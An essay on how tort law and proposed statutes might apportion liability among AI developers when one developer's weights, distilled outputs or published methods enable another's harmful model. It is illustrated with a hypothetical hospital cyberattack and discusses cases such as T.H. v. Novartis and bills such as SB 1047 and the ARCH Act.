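# Apportioning liability when an earlier AI model or published method enables a later dangerous system

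## How one developer's work enables another's model, and how tort law divides a loss

Apportionment is the division of a loss among the parties legally responsible for it. Artificial intelligence makes this harder because developers build on each other's work. Suppose a company, Elm, releases an AI model that breaks into hospital computer systems and does $100 million of damage. Elm made the model by downloading one that a second company, Alder, had published and training it further on thousands of answers from a third company's commercial model. The third company is Birch. Elm used a training method that researchers at a fourth company, Cedar, had described in a paper. The hospitals can sue Elm. It is less clear whether Alder, Birch and Cedar owe part of the $100 million, and how a court or legislature should decide each company's share.

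A capability spillover is an ability that one developer's system gains from another developer's weights, outputs or published methods. Elm, the later developer, gained such a spillover from the earlier developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar.

### Weights, outputs and methods

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the first words of a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a model as essentially a vast array of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights through training rather than by hand. It collects an enormous body of text, has the model predict pieces of it, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This first stage, pre-training, uses so much computing power ("compute") that most developers rent it from a few cloud companies.

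Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It usually costs a small fraction of what pre-training costs because it starts from weights that already work. The same procedure can add a skill or remove a safeguard. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the replies, and trains the student to give similar ones. This requires only ordinary customer access, so some US developers could accuse rivals of distillation in 2026 without alleging that anyone had stolen weights.

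Weights pass on more than the other two channels do. Alder's download gave Elm everything Alder's model could do, including abilities that Alder had never noticed or had tried to suppress, and let Elm alter any of it. Alder cannot take the copy back. But later work on a downloaded model matters more than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. The more Elm added at that stage, the weaker the case for tracing the damage to Alder.

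Distillation mainly transfers the skills that the outputs demonstrate. If Elm asked Birch's model about network security, the student learned network security and probably little of that model's skill in contract law. The student also has to be capable enough to learn from the replies, so Elm needed a decent model to start with, and it used Alder's. Distillation therefore tends to occur alongside another channel, and one dangerous skill can have two sources that are hard to separate.

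A paper gives its readers a method, but Elm could not have used Cedar's without compute, data and engineers who could make it work. The method was also available to every other reader, and another group might have published the same idea a few months later. Cedar's contribution may therefore have added very little to what Elm could do, even if it mattered a great deal to the field.

### What a court asks before it divides anything

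Tort law lets people who have suffered harm sue for compensation. In the United States, judges have made most of it, state by state. Ramakrishnan finds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present. To win a negligence claim, the hospitals must prove a duty, a breach of that duty, an injury, and two kinds of causal link between the breach and the injury.

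A negligence claim first requires a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, which everyone owes to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not come from a contract, although a contract can sometimes limit it. That matters for published weights, which usually come with a licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a 2026 position paper, notes that such licences set liability terms for whoever builds on the model, but the hospitals never agreed to Alder's licence. However, negligence law protects against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so a hospital that lost revenue but no property might not be owed a duty by anyone.

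Breach is a failure to take the care that the duty requires. Under California's standard instruction, jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. For Alder, breach might depend on whether it tested its model for hacking ability before publishing the weights. Courts give considerable weight to industry safety standards when deciding breach.

An act is a but-for cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Several parties can be but-for causes of the same harm. If Elm's model needed both Alder's weights and Birch's answers to break into the hospitals, then both firms are but-for causes of the entire $100 million loss. Meeting the test can expose a party to liability, but it doesn't determine the size of that party's share. The test can also exclude a party in a way that seems odd. If Elm would otherwise have downloaded an equally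 good model from someone else, Alder may fail the test even though its weights were in the system that did the damage.

Tort law also requires proximate cause, which means that the harm must be closely enough connected to the act. In practice, this often means that the harm was foreseeable. Earlier developers will contest this requirement most strongly, since Elm made its own decisions between their work and the harm to the hospitals. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to let a third party's misuse cut off liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. They also expect states to differ, as states have over gun manufacturers, where courts have shielded some manufacturers even from claims about foreseeable misuse.

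Strict liability removes the need to prove breach. It covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, and, in part, the sale of defective products. Whether it covers AI is unsettled. Courts are slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if software is a product, he argues, product liability would miss many open-source releases because they involve no commercial sale. Strict liability may well fail to reach open-source release, then, even though this channel passes on the most to later developers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that European law has moved further on components, with the revised Product Liability Directive extending strict liability to the makers of defective components and software.

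### Who pays when one party cannot

Suppose the hospitals prove their case against all four companies, the jury assigns 60% of the fault to Elm, 20% to Alder, 12% to Birch and 8% to Cedar, and Elm is bankrupt. Under several (or proportionate) liability, each company owes only its own share, so the hospitals collect $40 million and do not recover the remaining $60 million.

Under joint and several liability, the hospitals can demand the whole $100 million from any one of the four, and would probably choose the richest, say Alder. Alder can then sue the other liable parties for their shares, in what are called contribution claims, and recover $12 million from Birch and $8 million from Cedar. Elm's $60 million share remains unpaid. If the law leaves that gap with Alder, Alder bears $80 million of the loss with 20% of the fault. If the law spreads the gap among the solvent parties in proportion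 to their fault, Alder pays $50 million, Birch $30 million and Cedar $20 million. Contribution claims work only against parties who are themselves liable, so if the court holds that Cedar owed the hospitals no duty, Alder gets nothing from Cedar.

States differ on which rule applies, and some use both. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, points out that Nevada and Oregon generally impose proportionate liability in negligence but keep joint and several liability for certain environmental harms. It proposes a similar exception for negligent deployers and users of generative AI. Its results suggest that jurors are unlikely to invent fault in an innocent company just so the victim can collect from someone solvent, which is an obvious worry about such an exception. The choice of rule may matter more to earlier developers than their exact percentage of fault,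 because a small later developer can do far more damage than it can pay for. Under joint and several liability, a well-funded company several steps earlier in the chain then becomes the natural target.

### An unknown source or several known contributors

People who write about shared liability often run together two problems that call for different arithmetic.

In one kind of case, a single party caused the harm and nobody can tell which. For example, ten firms sell an identical pill, one pill injures a patient, and the pharmacy's records are gone. Courts devised market-share liability for drug cases of this kind, dividing the loss among firms in proportion to their sales. Sales are used because they approximate the probability that a firm made the pill. A firm with 30% of the sales had roughly a 30% chance of having made it, so over many such patients the firm pays for about as much injury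 as it caused.

In the other, the contributors are known, and each added something: Elm used Alder's weights, Birch's answers and Cedar's paper. The court needs to measure how much each party added, rather than estimate the probability that each was the one responsible. Sales are a poor measure of contribution. Cedar may sell nothing, and Alder gave its model away, so both could have a market share near zero. Birch may have the largest share of the four because its product is popular with accountants, but that has no bearing on how much Elm's model learned from Birch's answers about breaking into hospitals.

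Most spillover cases are of this second type, though not all. Ramakrishnan observes that when an attacker uses an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), the victims will often struggle to show which model it was, whereas a company that runs its model as an online service can keep logs. If any of five published models could have enabled the attack, the source is unknown. Both problems can also arise in one lawsuit. Elm's records might show that it distilled a commercial model without showing whether the teacher was Birch's or a competitor's. A court could then decide how much the distillation contributed, and divide only that portion of the liability between Birch and the competitor according to how likely each one's model was to have been the teacher.

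### What the courts have decided so far

No court appears to have apportioned a loss between an earlier and a later AI developer. The closest case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app killed himself. His mother sued the app's maker and Google, where the maker's two founders had worked on a language model called LaMDA. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

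In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the claims against Google, one of which treated Google as the maker of a component. The judge held that Google had supplied no component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. But the judge let the claim proceed because the complaint also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had provided computing services without which there would have been no product. A separate claim that Google had knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong also proceeded. The judge's distinction is close to the one between Cedar's paper and a direct transfer of technology, although this is an early ruling that takes the plaintiff's allegations as true.

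Google and Character.AI settled the case in January 2026, before the court reached the question of how to divide liability. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) had quoted Google as calling the two companies "entirely separate". The settlement terms are undisclosed, and Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings.

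Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, gives the fullest recent account of what existing law lacks. Hilbert, a communication scholar who has testified as an expert in AI litigation, thinks the law can handle most cases by grading each party by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. He names four gaps: how much each party contributed, what a plaintiff must prove about a system whose inner workings nobody can see, harms that emerge only after release, and courts that take years to respond.

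His example of the first gap is a chain in which one company supplies data, a second trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. He writes that each company's share is difficult to prove, and he looks for templates in the pooled funds that pay for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents, and in Superfund, the US law on cleaning up toxic waste. Superfund usually makes a polluter liable for the whole harm unless it proves a reasonable basis for dividing it. This is harsher than his description, in which each polluter is liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. Applied to AI, the usual rule would put the burden of measuring spillovers on the developers, who hold the training records.

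Hilbert's chain has a place for Alder but no obvious place for Birch, whose answers Elm copied, or for Cedar. His two gaps in time also don't settle how far back to look, because they run forward from release, while a spillover may reach back through years of earlier models and papers. A rule based on current market share would charge each developer by its share of the market around the time of the harm. A rule based on cumulative contribution would charge it for everything it had added to the danger since a chosen starting year, whether or not it still sold anything when the harm occurred.

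## Deciding whether an earlier developer owes anything

A court can divide a loss only among parties that are liable for it. Even if most of what Elm's model could do came from Alder's weights, Alder's share is zero if it owed the hospitals no duty or took reasonable care. Deciding whether Alder is liable can therefore affect what each party pays more than the choice between market share and cumulative contribution. A legislature could create liability by statute, as some bills propose, but until one does, the common law determines which parties are liable.

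The hospitals' main difficulty is that Elm's product did the damage. Courts are generally reluctant to make one company pay for harm done by another company's product, and they have allowed only narrow exceptions.

### Valves, pumps and other people's asbestos

The California Supreme Court applied the usual rule in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). A Navy seaman had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and his family sued the companies that had made valves and pumps for warships. He had started working near that equipment more than 20 years after it was installed. By then routine maintenance had replaced the original parts, and the asbestos that could have made him ill came from other manufacturers. The court held that the valve and pump makers owed him no duty. It later explained this result in *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017) by noting that a manufacturer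 normally has no control over the design of other companies' products or the warnings on them.

Ramakrishnan notes that courts have hesitated to impose strict liability on the maker of a sound component that another manufacturer builds into a defective product, partly because the component maker cannot insure against every possible use. He thinks this concern is arguably greater for AI models, which have far more possible uses than a valve.

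The rule has an exception where the defendant's own product contributed substantially to the harm. This exception could apply to Alder because Elm's model contains Alder's weights, in altered form, whereas the valve makers' products did not contain the asbestos that could have killed the seaman. If the downloaded weights already had the ability to break into hospital systems, *O'Neil* gives Alder little protection. If Elm added that ability by training on Birch's answers, Alder's model looks much more like a sound component. A court may therefore need to know where the ability came from before deciding whether Alder is liable at all.

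### The brand-name drug cases

Brand-name drug makers have sometimes had to answer for pills that other companies made and sold. Elizabeth Conte spent almost four years taking metoclopramide, a reflux drug approved for 12 weeks of use, and developed an incurable neurological disorder. She had taken only generic versions, but she sued Wyeth, the maker of the brand-name version, Reglan, over the safety information it had published.

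In *Conte v. Wyeth, Inc.* (2008), the California Court of Appeal let Conte's claim against Wyeth proceed. Wyeth argued that this was really a product liability suit and that it had not made the product. The court replied that negligence is a separate basis for liability. Conte alleged that Wyeth had been careless with information on which doctors would foreseeably rely, even when the pharmacist supplied a generic. Her doctor declared that he had not relied on Wyeth's information, but he also testified that he had probably read it during his training and generally consulted the reference book in which it appeared. That was enough to leave the question of reliance for trial. The generic makers, which had sold the pills, won their part of the case because Conte could not show that her doctor had relied on anything from them.

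*T.H.* went further. The plaintiffs, twins with autism, alleged that generic terbutaline, which their mother took in 2007 to prevent premature labour, had damaged their brains before birth. Novartis had once made the brand-name version but sold all its rights in December 2001. The California Supreme Court held that neither the sale nor the mother's use of a generic removed Novartis's duty of care. The court took the twins' allegations as true and decided only whether a duty could exist. According to *California Supreme Court Recognizes "Innovator Liability"*, by the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, the justices were unanimous about users of generics but split 4–3 on liability after the sale.

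A federal requirement that generic drugs carry the same warning label as the brand-name drug was central to the reasoning. Only the brand-name maker can strengthen a warning without first getting approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The US Supreme Court had therefore held in 2011 that patients could not sue generic makers under state law for an inadequate label. Because the labels must match, a brand-name maker knows that any flaw in its own label will appear on every generic. A duty to people who take generics also requires nothing extra of the brand-name maker, since federal law already obliges it to keep the label accurate.

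The court thought that after the sale, a new owner might well not correct a label that the old owner had neglected. The new owner could assume that the previous company had checked the research, or could have the same commercial reasons for silence, since nearly half of all terbutaline prescriptions were for preventing premature labour. The six-year gap could still defeat the twins' claim on causation, but it did not affect whether Novartis owed a duty. Novartis could be liable only for what it had done while it held the rights, even if the injury came years later.

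Novartis also objected that brand-name makers would become insurers of the whole market even though they might have only a small fraction of its sales. The court answered that a maker would pay only for injuries caused by deficiencies in its own label. This gives some indirect support for basing liability on contribution rather than sales, and for looking back to the years in which a company had control. The support is indirect because the court was not calculating anyone's share.

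Other judges have been much more cautious. Justice Carol Corrigan accepted the duty to people who take generics, but only because of the federal copying rule. In her partial dissent, she wrote that a duty lasting beyond the sale had no logical stopping point, and she cited a federal case where a gap of less than two years was too long. *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp* (2018), a case note from the Food and Drug Law Institute, reports that other courts had not held the former maker liable in similar cases.

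Two other state supreme courts ruled on generics in 2018. In *Rafferty v. Merck*, the Massachusetts court rejected liability for ordinary negligence but allowed it for recklessness. A patient there must show that the brand-name maker intentionally failed to update its label when it knew, or had reason to know, of an unreasonable risk of death or grave injury. In *McNair v. Johnson & Johnson*, the West Virginia court rejected all such claims because the defendant had neither made nor sold the drug the patient took.

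### Whether anything in AI resembles the label

No law makes one developer copy another's model. Elm chose to use Alder's weights and was free to change them, which it did. This is the most obvious reason to doubt that the drug cases extend to AI, since even Corrigan's limited agreement depended on the copying being compulsory.

In practice, a downloaded model partly resembles the inherited label in *T.H.* The model has all the flaws of the original until someone trains them away. A small developer may lack the money or expertise to look for them, and may also assume that the original developer already has. The majority in *T.H.* made much the same point about a new owner that inherits a label, but it also relied on the fact that the new owner could not weaken the label without the FDA's approval. A court that wanted to apply *T.H.* to weights could rely only on the tendency of inherited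 flaws to go uncorrected.

The documentation that developers publish with a model is a closer match. Suppose Alder tested its model carelessly and announced that it had found no dangerous hacking ability, and Elm skipped its own tests because of the announcement. The hospitals could then make the same argument as Conte, that the defendant gave out false safety information and that someone foreseeably relied on it. This argument does not depend on compulsory copying. California's courts have accepted similar claims against a magazine that endorsed a defective pair of shoes, and against a school district whose misleading reference helped a former employee get a job at another school, where he molested a student. But Elm must have actually relied on Alder's assurance that the model could not hack, and it did not if it set out to build a hacking tool.

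The remaining route is ordinary negligence in releasing, guarding or selling access to a model. How well it works depends on how the ability left the earlier developer's hands. (Cedar's paper is a separate matter, because liability for publishing research runs into free-speech law.)

### Weights released on purpose

Alder published its weights, so nobody disputes that it meant others to use them. It probably owed the hospitals the general duty of care, but a court could make an exception on policy grounds. Courts have held, for example, that a car dealer has no duty to check whether a customer has a valid driving licence. Some people in the AI industry want a similar exemption. Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who argues that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption indefensible, but he does not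 settle how far a developer should be liable for other people's misuse or modifications.

Whether product liability could also apply depends on why the developer released the model. If Alder gave its model away to attract customers to its paid services, the release was arguably commercial distribution, but a research group's release of the same model with no commercial motive almost certainly would not be. Negligence can apply in both cases, which is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring it.

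The hospitals could argue that Alder breached its duty by publishing at all, since it could not then stop anyone from fine-tuning the safeguards away. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that the law would require every model builder, from an unpaid hobbyist to a paid expert, to know what a reasonably prudent one knows, but not to apply research that is not yet established in practice. The weakness of safeguards on published weights is already well known, so Alder would have trouble pleading ignorance. A careful developer would also test what its model can do with the safeguards removed.

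Alder can answer that publication had benefits. Outside researchers can study the model's inner workings, and defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If equally capable hacking models were already available, publishing one more added less danger. A jury can weigh all of this under negligence law, so whether a release was careless might depend on when it happened.

Elm's own choices are Alder's best defence. Choi thinks a developer has a stronger argument that harm was unforeseeable when someone else has retrained the model and it behaves very differently from the original. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that supplies weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnoses a patient. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable unless that developer had some reason to expect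 the university to be careless. Alder's defence is stronger if Elm spent months teaching the model an ability that the download lacked than if Elm only removed a safeguard, since Alder could have predicted that someone would remove it.

### Weights stolen

Suppose Alder had kept its weights private, and an employee had stolen them for Elm. Alder sold and distributed nothing, so product liability does not apply. Ramakrishnan concludes that it also does not apply when an adversary intercepts weights on the way to a government tester, or when a developer gives a copy to an outside evaluator without discovering that a thief works there. Negligence can apply in all three cases.

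The closest precedent is *United States v. Stevens* (2008). Robert Stevens died in the 2001 anthrax attacks, and his widow alleged that the anthrax had come from a government laboratory with inadequate security. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse. The court did not decide whether the laboratory had been careless.

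The thief's crime does not necessarily protect Alder from liability either. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, a criminal act does not cut off liability if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. Security is supposed to prevent theft, and if the theft of dangerous weights was foreseeable, so was the possibility that the thief would use them or pass them to someone who would.

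However, anthrax is lethal as it stands and has few uses, while most language models are general tools, so the two are not obviously alike. Ramakrishnan claims only that courts often decline to exempt the holder of a dangerous item from liability after a theft, at least where the harm is severe and highly foreseeable. The comparison works best for a model whose developer had already found that it could attack critical infrastructure.

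The hospitals must also show that better security would have prevented the theft of the weights. This is plausible if one employee could copy them unnoticed, but much less so if the thief was a foreign intelligence service that could have defeated any reasonable precaution, because Alder's carelessness would then have made no difference.

### Outputs distilled with permission

Birch might have sold Elm access under a contract that allowed Elm to train on the answers. No court appears to have decided whether a teacher model's developer is liable for what a student model does, so we have to reason by analogy.

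The university example is the closest. Birch supplied something useful to a customer, which then decided for itself what to build. By that reasoning Birch should not be liable unless it had grounds for suspicion. It may well have had grounds, since it could see what Elm was asking. A request for thousands of worked examples of how to get into a hospital network, unlike a request for thousands of contract summaries, should prompt someone to ask who the customer is. Birch could have checked Elm's identity, refused certain prompts or closed the account, whereas Alder could do none of this once its weights were public.

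Birch would reply that it controlled its own answers but not the student. Elm chose the questions, selected the replies, combined them with Alder's weights and decided to release the result. The student is also a different model from the teacher, so Choi's point about retraining is relevant. In *O'Neil*, the manufacturers' lack of control over the later product counted heavily in their favour.

The position changes if Elm fine-tuned Birch's model through Birch's own online service. Ramakrishnan writes that the developer in such an arrangement keeps control of the customised copy and can withdraw access to it. Birch would then have a continuing chance to stop the harm, and would find it harder to argue that the customised model was somebody else's product.

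### Outputs distilled against the terms of use

Commercial terms of use often forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. If Elm trained on Birch's outputs anyway, through hundreds of accounts in false names, Birch is also a victim, and jurors may sympathise with it.

The prohibition does not settle the hospitals' claim. Birch's terms, like Alder's licence, do not bind the hospitals, and writing a rule is not the same as taking reasonable care to enforce it. In *T.H.*, the California Supreme Court restated the principle that people may ordinarily assume others will obey the law, but not once they know, or should know, that someone is not obeying it. Breaking a contract is not quite the same as breaking the law, but the reasoning applies fairly well to both. Birch could rely on its terms until it had reason to suspect Elm. If it noticed hundreds of linked accounts asking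 about network intrusion and kept answering, it would be much more exposed to liability. Its terms might even be used against it as evidence that it foresaw the distillation.

*Stevens* helps the hospitals less than it first appears to, because the anthrax was locked away from the public, while Birch would sell answers to almost anyone. The hospitals also need to show that Birch was careless about danger. If it blocked distillation to protect its revenue and did so badly, it was careless with its own money, which does not wrong the hospitals. They might have a case if Birch allowed only verified security professionals to get help with hacking, and Elm got past a check that barely worked. Dangerous misuse by an unverified customer would then be the hazard that made Birch's conduct negligent.

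### When the evidence of causation is thin

In all four situations the hospitals must connect the careless part of the defendant's conduct to their loss. For example, they must prove both that Alder skipped a safety test and that running it would have changed the outcome, perhaps because Alder would have seen the result and kept the weights private. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that AI models are so opaque that plaintiffs will often fail at this step.

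Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the defendant was clearly at fault. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a crew member who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The court awarded full damages even though nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

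This leniency could matter a good deal for earlier developers. Ramakrishnan applies it to a cyberattack in which a released model may have been essential, but the evidence is unclear. A judge who has seen strong evidence of carelessness might let a jury decide whether the model was essential, but would not have to. A careless developer found liable on weak evidence of causation could still have good grounds to dispute the size of its share, because the judge's decision would not establish how much the model contributed.

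### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil would avoid many of these questions through strict liability. In Ramakrishnan's summary, Weil argues that some AI failures will come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a victim suing in negligence would lose because they could not identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. He also argues that negligence law does not question the decision to carry on a dangerous activity, provided that the defendant does it carefully. Strict liability would make developers pay for the harm whether or not they were careful, which would give them a reason to ask whether they should build the system at all. If AI brings benefits that developers cannot charge for, Weil would have the government subsidise it.

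Ramakrishnan thinks Weil misdescribes negligence. Courts do treat the decision to release something as the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to take. A developer that releases a model despite a large risk it cannot explain is in a similar position. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI lawsuits in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

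He points out that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decisions about particular abilities. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses a piece of code will have its model refuse to write that code, however useful it is to everyone else. Only a very finely targeted subsidy would correct this, and he doubts that a legislature could design one.

He also argues that strict liability works badly when the possible harm exceeds what the developer owns. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster bankrupts the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company took reasonable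 care, and so spare it from liability.

These replies are persuasive about a developer's own model but less complete for an earlier developer. Alder might run every reasonable test and still supply weights from which Elm's training produces an ability that nobody could have foreseen. Alder's share under negligence is then zero, and if Elm is bankrupt the hospitals may recover nothing. Strict liability could make Alder liable for a share, but applied generally it would also cover the developer that supplied the careless university, and every other supplier whose customer makes a mistake.

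A narrower strict liability rule might cover only exceptionally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that courts would struggle to decide which abilities qualify. If the rule covers running an attack on critical infrastructure, it is unclear whether it should also cover finding flaws in sophisticated code. He thinks courts could answer only by weighing risks against benefits, which they already do more openly under negligence law. The rule would also depart from existing doctrine, since courts have generally refused to impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities on those who merely sell dangerous items. Courts are therefore more likely to apply negligence for now.

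| How the ability reached the later developer | Likely answer under negligence | Weakest point in that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights released on purpose | Liable if the release was careless and the dangerous ability was already in the weights; probably not if the later developer added it | A court could rule out any duty on policy grounds, or a jury could find that the benefits justified release |
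| Weights stolen | Probably liable if security was careless and the danger was known | A general-purpose model may be too unlike anthrax, and a skilled thief might have defeated good security |
| Outputs distilled with permission | Probably not liable, unless the customer or its prompts gave cause for suspicion | The developer could see the prompts, and in hindsight a jury may find them suspicious |
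| Outputs distilled against the terms of use | Probably not liable until the developer had reason to know of dangerous misuse | No close precedent exists, and the terms may show that the developer foresaw the distillation |

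## How statutes and bills treat modified and distilled models

Legislators can replace the common law's case-by-case analysis with a written rule for when an earlier developer stops being responsible for a model derived from its own. The rules they have drafted so far use different measures, including the computing power the later developer used or the money it spent, the years since release, and the change in the product's risk.

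Most of these rules appear in laws that impose duties on developers, such as testing a model or publishing a safety plan. A developer that neglects such a duty may owe the state a penalty, but the hospitals receive none of it. They can recover their $100 million only under a law that creates liability. A breach may help them show that the developer was careless, but they would still have to win a negligence claim. Legislators often choose which developers a duty law covers in order to spare small firms paperwork, so its coverage can be a poor guide to who should pay for a disaster.

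### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, makes a chain of developers liable. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 as a model bill for US states. It makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The attack on the hospitals would probably qualify only as a disruption of infrastructure.

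Liability falls on the "chain of development", the sequence of frontier developers whose acts or omissions contributed to the harmful capabilities, through work on the model itself or on "any predecessor model". The chain expressly includes the developer of a base model that was fine-tuned or distilled into the harmful one, any developer that materially improved the model, and any that released weights or "other technical artifacts" that made the deployment possible. Birch is therefore part of this chain, though it was not part of Hilbert's.

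Everyone in the chain must be a frontier developer, however. The bill applies that term only to those who have conducted or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and who develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The drafters put the figure in square brackets, which invites each state to choose its own.

A contributor is not liable if its work was so remote in time or function that "no reasonable factfinder could conclude" it was a proximate cause. American judges use much the same standard when deciding whether to keep a question from the jury. It is hard for a defendant to meet, so most arguments about remoteness would go to the jury.

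Liability is joint and several. Contribution claims within the chain depend on "proportionate causal contribution", and the bill lists three considerations:

- how far each developer's contribution to the capabilities was a proximate cause of the harm
- how much it contributed to the way the model was deployed
- the "temporal and functional proximity" of its actions to the harm

The list omits sales, so the bill favours contribution over market share. The third consideration partly offsets this emphasis on contribution by reducing the shares of developers whose work is old, but the bill does not specify how much each year should count. Suppose Alder supplied 60% of the dangerous ability four years before the attack, and Birch supplied 40% a month before it. Under the bill, one court could keep the 60–40 split and another could reverse it. The first consideration is also awkward, since courts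 usually treat proximate cause as a yes-or-no question rather than a matter of degree. The bill also does not specify who pays an insolvent developer's share.

A separate clause makes a developer that releases open weights strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any deployment or derived model, if the harm occurs within five years of the release. It is unclear whether this clause limits Alder's liability or adds to it, because Alder is also in the chain of development, and the general rule for the chain has no time limit or foreseeability requirement. If the attack came in the sixth year, Alder would argue that the specific clause displaces the general rule, and the hospitals would reply that no wording in the bill provides for that. The drafters probably meant the clause as a limit, since it would otherwise add very little. On that reading, a company that keeps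 its weights private would remain liable after a company that published them no longer was, even though only the private company can still withdraw its model.

The exemptions have less effect than they appear to, because only frontier developers in the chain are liable in the first place, and no frontier developer can claim an exemption. Those listed include deployers, cloud companies, end users, accredited universities, and suppliers of datasets, software tools and model components. A university would therefore probably be liable in the same way as a company if it had trained its own frontier model, and would not need the exemption otherwise. Suppliers of components qualify if what they supply is not, "standing alone, a high-capability AI model", but that term is undefined.

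They also did not address a teacher model whose developer had forbidden distillation. The definition mentions neither consent nor care. Birch could argue that Elm's deception, rather than anything Birch did, gave the student the ability. But the definition counts omissions as well as acts, and strict liability makes Birch's precautions irrelevant. A court would probably place Birch in the chain and leave it to argue remoteness. Negligence law is much more lenient, since Birch would probably owe nothing until it had reason to suspect dangerous misuse. A state that prefers the more lenient result could include only those teacher developers that permitted the distillation or failed to take reasonable steps against it. The same gap exists for stolen weights.

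### California's bill and New York's statute

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have extended the original developer's duties to derivatives of its model, up to a fixed amount of compute. AGORA's database of AI laws includes the text as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor any "covered model derivative" caused or materially enabled a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

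A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. A fine-tuned model that did not meet both thresholds was meant to remain a derivative, and so the original developer's responsibility. But the clause on fine-tuned derivatives was clumsily drafted. Read literally, it covers only those that cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap fine-tuning that people use to strip safeguards.

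*SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes an earlier draft of the bill that released the original developer once someone had fine-tuned the model with more than 25% of its original compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, this relative threshold is 5 × 10²⁵, fairly close to the fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, the relative threshold rises to 2.5 × 10²⁶, while the fixed threshold is only 3% of the original compute. As models grow, a fixed threshold therefore releases the original developer after less fine-tuning relative to the original compute.

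SB 1047 defined every kind of derivative as a "copy" of the covered model. Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers instead of copying that model, so distilled models fell outside the definition.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model and spent more than $5 million on compute. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". It also required large developers to test whether their models could be used to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Because the definition included distilled models, a company like Birch would have had to consider distillation before release.

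Under the original text, if someone else's action intervened, the harm counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the action was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The text also transferred a developer's duties to the buyer if the developer sold all its rights in a model. The California Supreme Court decided roughly the opposite in *T.H.*, where Novartis's duty of care survived the sale of its drug.

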